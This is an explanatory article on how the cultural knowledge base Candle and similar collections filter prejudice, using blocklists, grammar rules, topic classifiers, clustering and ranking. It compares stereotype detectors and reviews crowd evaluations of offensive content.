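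Regard was supposed to come closer to prejudice than sentiment does, but newer evidence casts doubt on this. Zhang and colleagues scored 1,000 items from StereoSet, each containing a stereotype, an anti-stereotype and an unrelated sentence. The stereotypes had lower sentiment and higher toxicity than the other sentences, but average regard was virtually the same for all three kinds. A score that stays the same for a stereotype and its opposite can't separate them, although Zhang and colleagues see this stability as a strength because it suggests that surface wording doesn't affect the measure. They used a different version of the classifier from Mehrabi and colleagues, and similar averages can hide differences between individual sentences, so the result doesn't rule out that regard picks up some prejudice.

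### Programs trained to recognise stereotypes

A program could also learn from sentences that people have labelled as stereotypes. Shejole and Bhattacharyya found that one earlier detector of this kind labelled "My dog is cute" as a gender stereotype and another labelled "Humans eat food" as a stereotype. On their own test set of 1,850 sentences, the two detectors scored 0.43 and 0.50 for stereotypes on F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A language model they trained scored 0.90.

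Shejole and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that that model had the advantage of training on sentences from the same dataset. Most of the neutral facts about groups in its training data came from Wikipedia and concerned matters such as currencies, sex ratios and the origins of religions. The model therefore learned to distinguish stereotypes from encyclopedia facts, whereas Candle, a cultural knowledge base, would need a program that can distinguish stereotypes from customs. The dataset's makers treat the Bengali sentence as a stereotype, so a detector trained on their definition might well flag much of what Candle records about food.

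Shejole and Bhattacharyya define a stereotype by its group, relation, attribute, and the community that holds the belief. The first three make up an ordinary triple, but the fourth isn't in the triple or in the wording of the sentence. A detector therefore needs information about what a particular society believes about a group, so Shejole and Bhattacharyya recommend that it not classify statements about groups missing from its training data. In a collection that covers hundreds of cultures, this could leave many statements unchecked.

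### Audits since 2025

Recent audits of knowledge bases have mostly counted who is in them. The largest audit covers GPTKB v1.5, a collection of about 100 million statements that researchers extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by repeatedly questioning it. It isn't a commonsense knowledge base, since it mainly contains facts about named people, places and works. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) found that Americans accounted for 31.5 percent of the nationalities in it, although they make up 4.3 percent of the world's population. The ratio of women to men was 39.5 among nurses and 0.38 among software engineers.

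GPTKB v1.5 had 1.16 women for every man. Its successor has about twice as many men as women (70,000 to 34,000), according to *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026). The successor also has 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) examines gender and geography in Wikidata, the volunteer-run database connected to Wikipedia.

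These audits measure the same kind of disparity in numbers that Mehrabi and colleagues measured, and they give little evidence about whether a statement is prejudiced. Ghosh and colleagues came closest to measuring polarity when they counted favourable facts, such as awards, and unfavourable ones, such as criminal convictions, about American politicians in each party. Democrats and Republicans both had about 0.36 favourable facts per member, and unfavourable facts were rare, at 0.0042 per Democrat and 0.0056 per Republican. A conviction is a claim about one person that someone can check in court records, so even a large gap between the parties would not have been evidence of prejudice.

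In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers directly about stereotyping in small samples of assertions about weddings and death. The speakers found it in 0 to 20 percent of the assertions, depending on the country and language.

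## What do word lists, sentence rules and classifiers remove?

Candle takes its sentences from ordinary web pages, which are bound to contain prejudice. It filters them with a list of forbidden words, a set of grammatical rules, a classifier that sorts sentences by topic and some hand-written patterns. Nguyen and colleagues write that they used several filtering steps to reduce the prejudice and offensive material in Candle, but by their description only the word list targets offensive language directly. The classifier also removes some prejudice by rejecting sentences that fit none of its topics, though probably less for religions and occupations than for countries.

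Nguyen and colleagues give sentence counts for one part of the collection, food in 196 countries:

| Step | Sentences left | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Start with C4, which has already been through the word list | 8 billion | |
| Keep sentences that name a country or its people | 300 million | 96% |
| Keep general statements | 13 million | 96% |
| Keep statements about food | 769,000 | 94% |

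About one sentence in ten thousand gets through, but the share of prejudiced sentences falls only if a step removes them at a higher rate than other sentences. The search for country names probably raises that share. A sentence that insults a nationality usually names it, so the search keeps most such insults while dropping 96 percent of all sentences. If it kept every such insult, their share of the text would rise about 27-fold.

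### A list of forbidden words

Nguyen and colleagues chose C4 because its makers had already cleaned it, and they expected raw web text to contain a lot of noise and offensive material. Some of the cleaning is technical, such as dropping lines without final punctuation and pages with fewer than five sentences. Another step discards every page that contains any word from a "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

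This blocklist contains slurs and sexual words such as "porn" and "sex". Its original purpose was to keep these words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Applying it reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million. The removed pages made up 8 percent of the total but held 21 percent of the text, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

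The blocklist probably removes some prejudice, because it drops the whole page when it finds a listed slur, including any insults in milder language. But a page can call lawyers dishonest or the French "elitist" (a word strongly associated with them in StereoKG) without using an obscene word. Dodge and colleagues point out that people can express hatred without using any "bad" words. They recommend against blocklists for web text, partly for this reason and partly because the list also removes harmless pages.

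They also measured the tone of the text that remained. They began by giving 294,000 questions to UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. Each question compared two ethnicities and offered no basis for an answer. One mentioned an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together and asked which was a bad driver. The model's answers favoured "Jewish" 67.1 percent of the time and "Arab" 37.0 percent of the time.

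To see whether C4 could be the source of this difference, the researchers collected its paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab" and counted how often 250 strongly positive and 250 strongly negative words occurred in them. Positive words made up 73.2 percent of these occurrences in paragraphs with "Jewish" and 65.7 percent in paragraphs with "Arab".

The gap of 7.5 percentage points depends heavily on the choice of words. It shrank to 2.0 points with VADER's word list and to 1.4 with a short list based on the test questions, though it had the same direction with every list. It also varied by source, with figures of 74.0 and 69.5 percent in *New York Times* articles and 42.5 and 42.8 percent in Al Jazeera articles. Al Jazeera's low figures for both groups may well come from reporting on wars, which a count of negative words can't distinguish from hostility.

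These counts cover only the filtered version of C4, so they show that a difference in tone remained after filtering but not whether the blocklist had made it larger or smaller. A longer blocklist would be a poor remedy, because the difference is in how often ordinary words appear near a group's name.

### Rules about grammar

Candle next looks for general statements, using 27 rules from GenericsKB. The rules require a sentence to be short, begin with a capital letter and end with a full stop. They reject sentences with personal pronouns, digits, negations, verbs such as "would" and "should", or a main verb in the past tense. One rule rejects "bad words", but the examples in *GenericsKB* are "copyright" and "licence", which are typical of website small print.

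The aim is to remove anecdotes and sentences that make no sense out of context. The following invented sentences show what the rules do to a prejudice:

| Sentence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| My lawyer lied to me. | rejected | past tense, pronoun |
| Lawyers can be dishonest. | rejected | modal verb |
| Lawyers are not dishonest. | rejected | negation |
| Some lawyers are dishonest. | kept | the program records "some" separately |
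| Lawyers are dishonest. | kept | breaks no rule |

The rules therefore remove the personal grievance but keep the generalisation that somebody might draw from it. They also remove cautious versions of that generalisation and denials of it. A web page defending lawyers could lose its defence at this step, while any blunt statement of the accusation on the same page gets through. None of the rules checks whether a generalisation is fair. Candle relaxes some of them for particular topics, so these results may not hold throughout the collection.

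GenericsKB also filtered sentences by content. Crowd workers labeled 10,000 sentences according to whether each expressed a "useful, general truth", with instructions to reject anything subjective, vague or false. A classifier trained on these labels was right about 83 percent of the time on test sentences. GenericsKB used the classifier's scores to select the best sentences, and when two people checked 100 of these, 85 percent met the standard.

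Mehrabi and colleagues examined this selection when they found so many favourable and unfavourable statements in GenericsKB, including the one about lawyers as a menace to society. Such statements remained even though most of GenericsKB's text came from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites, which one might expect to be fairly polite, and a classifier had selected sentences that stated general truths. The classifier was trained on workers' judgements of whether a sentence was true and useful, and a worker who shares a prejudice may well consider a sentence expressing it to be both.

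### What is the sentence about?

The third filter sorts the remaining sentences by facet, Candle's term for a topic such as food, clothing or rituals. Training a classifier for this would normally require many hand-labeled examples. Nguyen and colleagues instead used BART, a language model that other researchers had already trained for natural language inference, which means estimating whether one sentence follows from another.

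Candle gives the model a sentence from the web and a second sentence of the form "This text is about F", where F is a facet, and the model estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. For "German October festivals are a celebration of beer and fun", the second sentences would include "This text is about drinks", "This text is about food" and "This text is about traditions". Several facets can score highly for the same sentence.

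The program runs the same test with counter-labels, which are topics that don't belong in the collection, such as politics and business. It accepts a sentence for facet F only if both of these conditions hold:

P(the text is about F) ≥ 0.5

P(the text is about C) ≤ 0.3, for every counter-label C

A sentence about a country's wheat exports might score 0.7 for food and still fail because it scores 0.8 for business. The researchers chose the two thresholds by testing values on a small dataset. Raising the first or lowering the second would make the filter stricter.

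The next table works through three sentences, with X standing for any nationality. The scores are illustrative and don't come from the model.

| Sentence | Highest facet score | Highest counter-label score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The X eat with chopsticks. | food, 0.92 | business, 0.04 | kept |
| The X are dishonest. | traditions, 0.11 | politics, 0.22 | rejected |
| The X eat disgusting food. | food, 0.94 | business, 0.03 | kept |

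The second sentence fails because dishonesty isn't a kind of food, drink, clothing, ritual or tradition, the only facets Candle has for countries. An equally sweeping compliment, such as "the X are brilliant", would fail for the same reason. The topic classifier is therefore probably Candle's most effective filter against prejudice about national character, although Nguyen and colleagues say its purpose is to organise the collection and remove irrelevant material.

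The third sentence passes because it is about food. The test doesn't check whether a sentence is respectful or true, so contempt for a group's cooking, dress or religious ceremonies can pass as easily as a description of them. People often express prejudice through remarks on these subjects. A stereotype in neutral words, like the claim that Bengalis eat rice and fish every day, would also pass.

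The classifier does fairly well at its intended task. Crowd workers rated how well sampled assertions about countries fitted their facets, and the average was 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 2. Food and traditions had the lowest average, 1.42, and drinks the highest, 1.51. Some sentences that don't belong under any facet evidently get through, and a few of those could be remarks about character.

### The assertions filed under "Other"

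Religions and occupations have an additional category called "Other". It holds 60,483 of the 217,860 assertions about religions (27.8 percent) and 159,239 of the 224,497 about occupations (70.9 percent). The assertions in these two "Other" categories make up about a fifth of Candle.

*Large-Scale Acquisition of Refined Commonsense Knowledge* (Nguyen, 2024), a doctoral dissertation that includes the work on Candle, explains how they got in. For religions and professions, the program first uses the inference model to check whether a sentence is "about religions" or "about professions". If it is, the program tries the usual facets and keeps the sentence under "Other" if none fits.

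The program can therefore keep a remark about character when it concerns an occupation, even if it would reject the same remark about a nationality. "Lawyers are dishonest" is not about food or clothing, but a model could easily judge it to be about professions. Candle also has a facet for behaviours, which it uses only for occupations, so a claim that lawyers lie to win cases could also be kept because it describes behaviour.

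Without the "Other" category, the collection would lose much of what is worth knowing about plumbers or web developers, which has little to do with what they eat or wear. But the category allows any assertion about a profession, so professions lack the protection that the narrow facets give to nationalities. How much prejudice got in this way is unknown, because Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge the offensiveness only of assertions about countries, which have no "Other" category.

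### Two hundred patterns written in a day

Near the end of the process, Candle groups similar sentences into clusters and then checks the clusters against about 200 patterns, each describing a string of characters to look for. One person wrote the patterns in a day. Candle drops a cluster if its summary sentence or many of its sentences match a pattern.

The patterns that Nguyen and colleagues mention filter out advertisements and misleading names, not prejudice. "The menu" and "the restaurant" usually indicate an advertisement for a particular restaurant. "American bison" and "German Shepherd" are animals whose names include a nationality. Without such a pattern, a sentence about what German Shepherds eat could end up as a fact about German food.

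Developers could write similar patterns to catch prejudice, such as a group's name followed by "are" and an insulting adjective. These would be easy to inspect and correct, but they would share the weakness of the keyword list that Mehrabi and colleagues tested, which missed most of the prejudiced sentences. For example, they would miss "the X eat disgusting food" unless someone had written a pattern for insults about food.

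### Keeping only neutral statements

Mehrabi and colleagues tried a filter aimed directly at prejudice. They applied their sentiment and regard classifiers to ConceptNet's triples and removed every triple that either one marked as positive or negative. They then trained COMeT, a language model that generates new triples, on those that remained.

To test the result, they gave the model a word for a social group and a relation, and had it complete the triple. Given "policeman" and "Causes", for example, the standard version of COMeT produced "death". People then rated 3,000 triples from the standard and filtered versions on whether each was neutral towards the group and whether it was valid.

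| | Standard COMeT | Filtered COMeT |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, according to people | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Neutral sentiment | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Neutral regard | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Quality, according to people | 55.8 | 49.9 |

The filtered version was more neutral on all three measures, and its regard scores differed a little less between groups. But its quality fell by 5.9 points, more than the 4.7 points it gained in neutrality. Mehrabi and colleagues published one result for each version, so chance differences in training could explain part of both changes.

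The loss of quality isn't surprising, because most of the statements that the regard classifier marks as unfavourable aren't prejudiced by human standards. The filter therefore discards a good deal of ordinary knowledge along with the prejudice, as well as every compliment. The gain in neutrality may be partly due to nonsense in the output. If the filtered model produced more triples that make no sense, people could have rated more of its output as neutral simply because those triples don't express an opinion of anybody.

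Removing all the non-neutral triples changed little, probably because most of the positive and negative statements in COMeT's output weren't copied from ConceptNet. In the audit of ConceptNet, only 4.5 percent of the statements about social groups had positive or negative sentiment, compared with about 37 percent in the standard COMeT's output. Some of the difference probably comes from the text that the underlying model, an early version of GPT, was trained on before it was trained on ConceptNet triples. The test itself may have added more, because the researchers requested ten completions for every pairing of a group with one of 34 relations. A model asked what a policeman causes will produce an answer even if it has learned nothing sensible on the subject.

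The experiment is therefore better evidence about models trained on a knowledge base than about the knowledge base itself. Someone who looks up statements directly in a filtered ConceptNet would not see the triples that the filter removed, but would still see the prejudices that both classifiers mislabeled as neutral, and would miss the unpleasant facts that they mislabeled as prejudice.

### Detectors built for stereotypes

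Candle has no filter of this kind. Nguyen lists detecting stereotypes as future work and suggests training detectors on existing collections of labelled sentences, so that users can decide which assertions to include in their systems. Researchers have since tested several kinds of detector, mostly on sentences written for tests or on ordinary text, not on commonsense knowledge bases.

The simplest method is to ask a general language model whether a sentence is a stereotype. *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection* (2025) did this with three small models and sentences from StereoSet. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for stereotypes and for other sentences.

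| Model | Without examples | With five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.65 |

A program that always gave the same answer would score 0.33 if half the sentences were stereotypes, so two of the models were useless without examples. Five examples raised all three models' scores considerably, but not enough for them to delete sentences without human review. The models are small by current standards, and larger ones may well do better.

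*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate filter. The filter uses a word list to find sentences that mention a group, then a small language model to pick out possible stereotypes, erring on the side of picking too many. A larger model describes the wording of each one, including how general the claim is and whether it sounds favourable. A formula fitted to human judgements turns this description into a strength score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes sentences that score above a chosen threshold.

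The larger model describes the wording instead of giving a verdict, which is meant to keep its own prejudices out of the decision. The descriptions also let a person see why a sentence received its score. On 237 simple sentences from StereoSet, though, the small model did so well alone that the scoring step added nothing. Ordinary text was harder to test on because stereotypes are rare in it, so Görge and colleagues selected 134 sentences on which existing detectors agreed to varying degrees.

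The scoring step might help less with a knowledge base than with news articles. Sweeping wording is one sign that a sentence is a stereotype, and it sets some sentences in a news article apart. In Candle, almost every sentence is a generalisation because the grammatical rules have removed the others. A score would then have to depend mainly on what the sentence claims about the group, such as whether it says that members use chopsticks or that they are dishonest. Görge (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models*, found that models were generally good at analysing the words for a group but sometimes struggled to judge the behaviour and features attributed to it.

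### Stereotypes that are only implied

Researchers use "implicit stereotype" in two senses, and filters have trouble with both. One is a stereotype that a sentence hints at without stating. *Semantic and Structural Analysis of Implicit Biases in Large Language Models*, another study from 2025, presents a detector for such hints in text written by language models. The study combines an analysis of meaning with a test of how the result changes when the model's attention to parts of the sentence is disturbed, which helps explain why the detector flagged the sentence.

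Stereotypes in friendly wording are particularly hard to filter. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which words were connected with GPT-3.5's choices on StereoSet. It accepts that positive words can also be stereotypical but argues that they generally do less harm to society. That may be right on average, but a filter built on this assumption would let through the claim that veterans must always remain unbreakable.

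The same study shows that a trained detector can be unreliable outside its own data. When the researchers trained BERT, a widely used language model, on one collection of stereotypes and tested it on another, it scored between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on the kind of group. Adding machine-generated training examples raised its scores to between 0.53 and 0.62, but made a smaller version of BERT worse in every category.

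In the other sense, which Görge and colleagues use, an implicit stereotype is a pattern that exists only in the data as a whole, such as one group's name appearing unusually often near words for crime. The difference in tone between paragraphs about Jewish and Arab people in C4 is another example. If a knowledge base had fifty assertions about weddings in one country and fifty about funerals in another, each assertion could be accurate and polite, but the collection would still give an odd impression of both countries. A filter that reads one sentence at a time can't detect such a pattern, and it could even create one by removing more sentences about one group than about another.

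Görge and colleagues therefore combine their filter with a second method, which rewrites some sentences to mention groups that are underrepresented in the data. That can work for a sentence such as "He is a software developer", where "she" could equally replace "he". It would introduce errors into a cultural knowledge base, since replacing one religion with another in a sentence about fasting would usually make the sentence false.

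### Using a language model as the judge

A language model used to judge sentences has biases of its own. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on labelling or rating texts. Their ratings shifted with signs of the writer's race or ethnicity, and all 19 rated texts differently depending on the dialect. The models rarely mentioned these signs when asked to justify their ratings.

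That study concerns prejudice about the people who write texts, whereas a filter for Candle would judge statements about groups. But if a model rates a dialect as more hostile, a filter that uses it might delete what members of a group say about themselves and keep an outsider's version in standard English. Nobody appears to have tested this on a commonsense knowledge base.

Hiding the group's name, as Mehrabi and colleagues did for their classifiers, would prevent a model from classifying a sentence by the name alone. But the model would then be unable to recognise a stereotype, because that depends on whether people commonly say such a thing about that particular group. A filter could classify each sentence with and without the name, and send it to a person if the results differ.

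*Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a system that helps designers write descriptions of imaginary users. A trained classifier labels sentences as stereotypes about gender, professions or Down syndrome and attaches a confidence score. The system never changes the text itself and always leaves people to decide what to change.

Flagging suits a knowledge base better than deletion, because a wrongly flagged statement takes some of a reviewer's time but isn't lost. The number of wrong flags could still be a problem. Suppose that one in a hundred of Candle's 1.1 million assertions were prejudiced, and that a detector found 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 10,000 prejudiced assertions and about 109,000 acceptable ones.

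## What do clustering and ranking do to stereotypes?

Clustering groups sentences with nearly the same meaning, and the size of a group shows how often a claim turned up. A detector that checks one sentence at a time can't use this information, so it gives the same result whether one person made the claim or thousands did.

Candle clusters the sentences for each subject and facet separately, for example all those about food in China. A language model called SentenceBert first converts each sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, as do "Fried Rice is a popular Chinese dish" and "Fried Rice is a famous dish from China".

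Candle uses hierarchical clustering. Each sentence starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two nearest clusters until the nearest two are more than a fixed distance apart. For food in 196 countries, this step grouped 769,000 sentences into 42,000 clusters, averaging about 18 sentences each.

Each cluster then needs one sentence to represent it. Picking the sentence nearest the middle of the cluster did not work well, so Nguyen and colleagues had one of the smaller GPT-3 models write a summary and kept only its first sentence. They summarised clusters of at least three sentences, up to the 500 largest for each subject and facet.

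Before the final check against the 200 hand-written patterns, Candle drops any cluster whose sentences have no recurring word or phrase. It also drops a cluster if its sentences come from too few websites, or if more than two thirds of them are identical. After all this, 8,800 clusters about food remained, or about 45 per country.

### Dropping what nobody repeats

If only one person writes that the X eat disgusting food, the sentence should remain a singleton, get no summary and drop out. The rule about duplicates and websites addresses insults that are copied across hundreds of pages. In a cluster of 30 sentences, 21 identical copies are enough for removal. But the rule would not remove a cluster in which 30 people insult the same cuisine in their own words on 25 websites.

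Candle's settings may also let some lone insults through. The program stops merging at a distance of 1.5, but two sentences whose vectors have nothing in common are only about 1.4 apart. Two leftover sentences can therefore merge even if they are about quite different things, although the method is stricter with larger clusters. A lone insult about Chinese food may end up among other remarks about Chinese food. GPT-3 would probably leave it out of the summary, but it would still be one of Candle's 1.1 million assertions, which are the individual sentences in the surviving clusters. A developer would have to use only the 60,000 or so summaries to get the full benefit of clustering as a filter.

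StereoKG allows a direct comparison of clusters and singletons, because Deshpande and colleagues kept both. Their questions and statements from Reddit and Twitter formed 610 clusters and left 6,993 singletons. They expected the clusters to represent stereotypes and cultural knowledge better, since a singleton might be one person's peculiar thought. Three student raters judged 100 triples, half from clusters and half from singletons. A triple counted as successful if it scored above the middle of the scale for making sense, being complete and being a stereotype or piece of cultural knowledge.

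| | Singletons | From clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Makes sense (0 to 2) | 1.55 | 1.70 |
| Is complete (0 to 2) | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| Is a stereotype or cultural knowledge (0 to 2) | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| Successful on all three | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| Rater had heard it before | 13% | 29% |
| Rater believed it (0 to 4) | 1.17 | 1.56 |

The clustered triples did better on every measure, but with about 50 triples in each half, the 15-point gap in success rate could be chance. Part of the gap may also arise because StereoKG represents each cluster by the triple that a grammar classifier rates most fluent, while a singleton has only one triple to choose from. The largest gain on the three quality scales was in completeness, as one would expect from picking the best-formed triple.

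Deshpande and colleagues were trying to collect stereotypes, so a higher success rate doesn't mean less prejudice. They counted an insulting triple as a success if it was clear and the raters recognised it as a stereotype. The last two rows show that raters had heard the clustered claims more than twice as often and believed them somewhat more, though their belief was still below the midpoint of the scale. Selecting repeated claims therefore seems to remove odd remarks and keep widely shared prejudices. These are probably more harmful to store, because a reader who already half believes a claim is less likely to question it.

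A stricter minimum doesn't solve this. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected cultural descriptions from TikTok and Reddit comments and discarded every cluster with fewer than five. About 13,000 clusters from each site passed. The researchers then looked for offensive and controversial content with a toxicity scorer, a trained classifier and a keyword list, and people checked what the classifier and keywords had found. This left 11,754 descriptions from TikTok and 11,236 from Reddit, so roughly one cluster in ten passed the minimum but failed moderation. Some of the removed clusters were probably harmless, because the toxicity limit was low and the same step removed personal information. Even so, Shi and colleagues warn that stereotypes may remain in the finished collection.

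Cluster size also measures only how many people made a claim, not how many disputed it. Candle's grammatical rules reject most sentences with a negation before clustering, so people who deny a stereotype have little chance of counting against it. CultureBank handles disagreement better. An optional step converts a comment that Japanese people don't tip into a vote against the claim that they do, and each description includes the share of comments that agree with it. For example, a description of tipping as uncommon in Australia has an agreement level of 0.5.

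For a contested stereotype, such a number would be a useful warning, but it still depends on who comments. Shi and colleagues found their TikTok material through the hashtags "#culturaldifference" and "#cultureshock", and they acknowledge that this favours whatever surprised people. Agreement among the comments therefore doesn't correct for reporting bias.

### How Candle decides what is interesting

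Candle also gives each cluster a score for how interesting it is. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to avoid bland statements such as "Chinese food is good" and "Firefighters work hard", which are very common on the web. The score is the plain average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

- **Frequency** is the size of the cluster compared with the largest and smallest clusters for the same subject and facet.
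- **Distinctiveness** is higher when fewer sentences make the same claim about any group.
- **Specificity** is the share of nouns in the summary.
- **Domain relevance** is the average probability that the topic classifier gave the sentences for their facet.

Distinctiveness starts from this formula:

distinctiveness = all sentences in the facet ÷ sentences in clusters that make the same claim about any group

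The program treats two clusters as containing the same claim if their summaries, with the groups' names hidden, have a similarity of at least 0.8. It then takes the logarithm of the result, which reduces very large values, and rescales it to between 0 and 1.

Suppose the facet contains 1,000 sentences about the food of many countries. A claim made only about country X, in 20 sentences, gets 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50. Praise repeated for every country, in 500 sentences altogether, gets 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2. The table also includes a claim with the minimum of three sentences. For the table, suppose also that 2 and 333 are the lowest and highest results in the facet, and that X's clusters range from 3 to 40 sentences.

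| Claim about X | Sentences about X | Sentences about any country | Formula | Distinctiveness | Frequency | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General praise | 40 | 500 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Claim made only about X | 20 | 20 | 50 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Rare claim made only about X | 3 | 3 | 333 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The claim that sets X apart ranks above praise that occurs in twice as many sentences about X. Specificity would probably widen the gap, since "X food is good" contains few nouns. The rare claim ties with the praise despite occurring in only three sentences, so ranking partly undoes clustering's preference for repetition.

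The score mainly affects which assertions a program uses first. In one of Candle's tests, GPT-3 had to guess a country from the five top-ranked assertions about it, with the country's name removed. It was right 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for assertions GPT-3 had written itself. The top-ranked assertions evidently include things that people associate with one particular country, and many stereotypes fit that description.

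### Can this favour stereotypes?

There is a theoretical reason to think so. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, model a stereotype as a belief that gives too much weight to whatever is more common in a group than in a comparison group. They measure this with a ratio:

representativeness = share of the group with a trait ÷ share of the comparison group with it

A trait can have a high ratio and still be rare. Only about 17 percent of Florida's residents are elderly, but Americans think of them as elderly because age is what most distinguishes Florida from the rest of the country. Similarly, people associate red hair with the Irish, although only about 10 percent of them have it. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies the same ratio to political stereotypes in language models.

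Candle's formula counts sentences instead of people, but like this ratio, it rewards whatever separates one group from the others. If writers already exaggerate those differences, a ranking that promotes them exaggerates them further. Bordalo and colleagues also point out that such stereotypes usually contain some truth and can be quite accurate, as with the belief that the Dutch are tall. A high score is therefore not evidence that a claim is false or offensive.

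To find the words most characteristic of each group in StereoKG, Deshpande and colleagues scored each word by how often it occurred with the group and how much more closely it was tied to that group than to the others. For the French, "croissants", "elitist" and "vulgar" all scored 5.09. The measure worked as intended, since people say all three things about the French in particular, but it doesn't distinguish insults from harmless associations.

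Other researchers use distinctiveness deliberately to find stereotypes. Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023), in *SeeGULL*, had language models generate about 81,000 pairs of a group and an attribute. They scored each pair with a measure closely related to Candle's frequency and distinctiveness, and sent the 1,000 top-scoring pairs for each world region to three annotators from that region. In each of the five regions whose totals they give, between 708 and 904 pairs were recognised as stereotypes by at least one annotator. The prompts, which contained known stereotypes, may explain most of this, and the annotators didn't see the low-scoring pairs for comparison. Of the nine example pairs the paper prints, the two with the highest scores associate a nationality with crime, and the lowest is (Nepalese, mountaineers). Those nine are only illustrations, but they show that high-scoring pairs can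 be seriously insulting.

*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) likewise looked for stereotypes by finding the words that statistically distinguish descriptions of one group from those of another. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) repeated this analysis with other models and again found words such as "resilience" for Black people and "heritage" for groups that aren't white. A ranking based on distinctiveness could move such complimentary stereotypes up.

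The formula should also rank some prejudices lower. People use many of the same insults against several groups. Among *SeeGULL*'s examples, "rude" is attached to three nationalities and "dishonest" to three others. Because Candle hides the group's name before comparing summaries, a generic insult loses distinctiveness, as generic praise does. The formula is most likely to favor stereotypes about only one group, such as a supposedly revolting dish or a ceremony that outsiders find absurd.

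Nobody appears to have tested whether Candle's ranking does this. The nearest evidence is in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues* (Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum, 2024), which presents Mango, a later collection of assertions that GPT-3.5 generated, ranked by frequency alone. Crowd workers rated samples of 300 assertions from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided stereotypes and offensive material. The sample from the whole collection averaged 1.61 and the sample from the 60,000 most frequent assertions averaged 1.65, so putting frequent assertions first did not lower the ratings. But frequency in Mango mostly reflects how often GPT-3.5 repeated an assertion, and the ranking has no distinctiveness score. A proper test would have people rate Candle's summaries for stereotyping, then compare the ratings of the top-ranked summaries with and without distinctiveness in the average.

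### Do the summaries soften the wording?

One could argue that GPT-3 makes stereotypes less harmful by rewriting them. It might turn a cluster of sneering remarks about a cuisine into "X food is known for its strong smell", which few people would find offensive.

Crowd workers rated the summaries higher than the original sentences. On scales from 0 to 2, plausibility rose from 1.21 to 1.50, familiarity from 0.93 to 1.15, and distinctiveness (how much an assertion set its subject apart) from 0.76 to 1.03. The gains reflect both the rewriting and the removal of small and repetitive clusters, so they don't show how much GPT-3 contributed. Workers marked 1 percent of each version as offensive, so there is no sign that summarizing made the statements less offensive.

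Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can remove an insult and keep the stereotype. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe imaginary Black and white people, then compared the results with what human participants had written for the same prompts. The models used more words from a list of stereotypes about Black people than the participants did, but only words that don't sound negative, such as "tall" and "athletic". Hostile words on the list, such as "lazy", never appeared. The effect could be much weaker in Candle, because it used an older model and its summaries had to follow source sentences.

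A summary can also make a claim sound more settled than its sources do. Shi and colleagues instructed their summarising model to include "only the dominating opinion" when comments conflicted. Human raters gave its summaries 89.7 percent for fidelity to the comments, but the researchers warn that the models they used could still produce biased summaries. CultureBank's agreement level records some of the disagreement that its summaries leave out, while Candle's summaries have no such number.

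Softer wording may make an assertion less offensive to read. But if the summary still says that a group's food smells, a chatbot that uses it can repeat the claim to a member of that group.

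## How much of the fall in offensive statements is due to the filters?

In their ethics statement, Nguyen and colleagues write that their filtering steps "significantly reduced the percentage of offensive assertions" compared with earlier work. Their crowd evaluation gives good evidence that Candle contains fewer offensive assertions than StereoKG and Quasimodo, but much weaker evidence that the filters caused the difference.

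### The crowd evaluation

The researchers drew 100 random assertions from each collection, about the five countries that StereoKG covers, which are the United States, China, India, Germany and France. They also included a small collection by Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson, who had asked American and Indian crowd workers about rituals such as birthdays and weddings. That collection covers only the United States and India, so its sample did too. The researchers tested Candle twice, once with its individual sentences and once with its cluster summaries.

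Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated each assertion's plausibility from 0 to 2 and said whether they considered it inappropriate or offensive. An assertion counted as offensive if at least one of the three said it was either. The 95 percent intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Collection | Offensive | 95% interval | Plausibility | Average length (characters) |
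|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoKG | 18% | 11–27% | 0.54 | 37 |
| Quasimodo | 13% | 7–21% | 0.68 | 32 |
| Acharya and colleagues | 2% | 0–7% | 1.32 | 102 |
| Candle, sentences | 1% | 0–5% | 1.21 | 69 |
| Candle, summaries | 1% | 0–5% | 1.50 | 73 |

Nguyen and colleagues reverse the first two rates in the text of their paper, giving 18 percent for Quasimodo and 13 percent for StereoKG. Nguyen's dissertation repeats the reversal. The table is more likely to be right, because StereoKG also did worse than Quasimodo in a later comparison.

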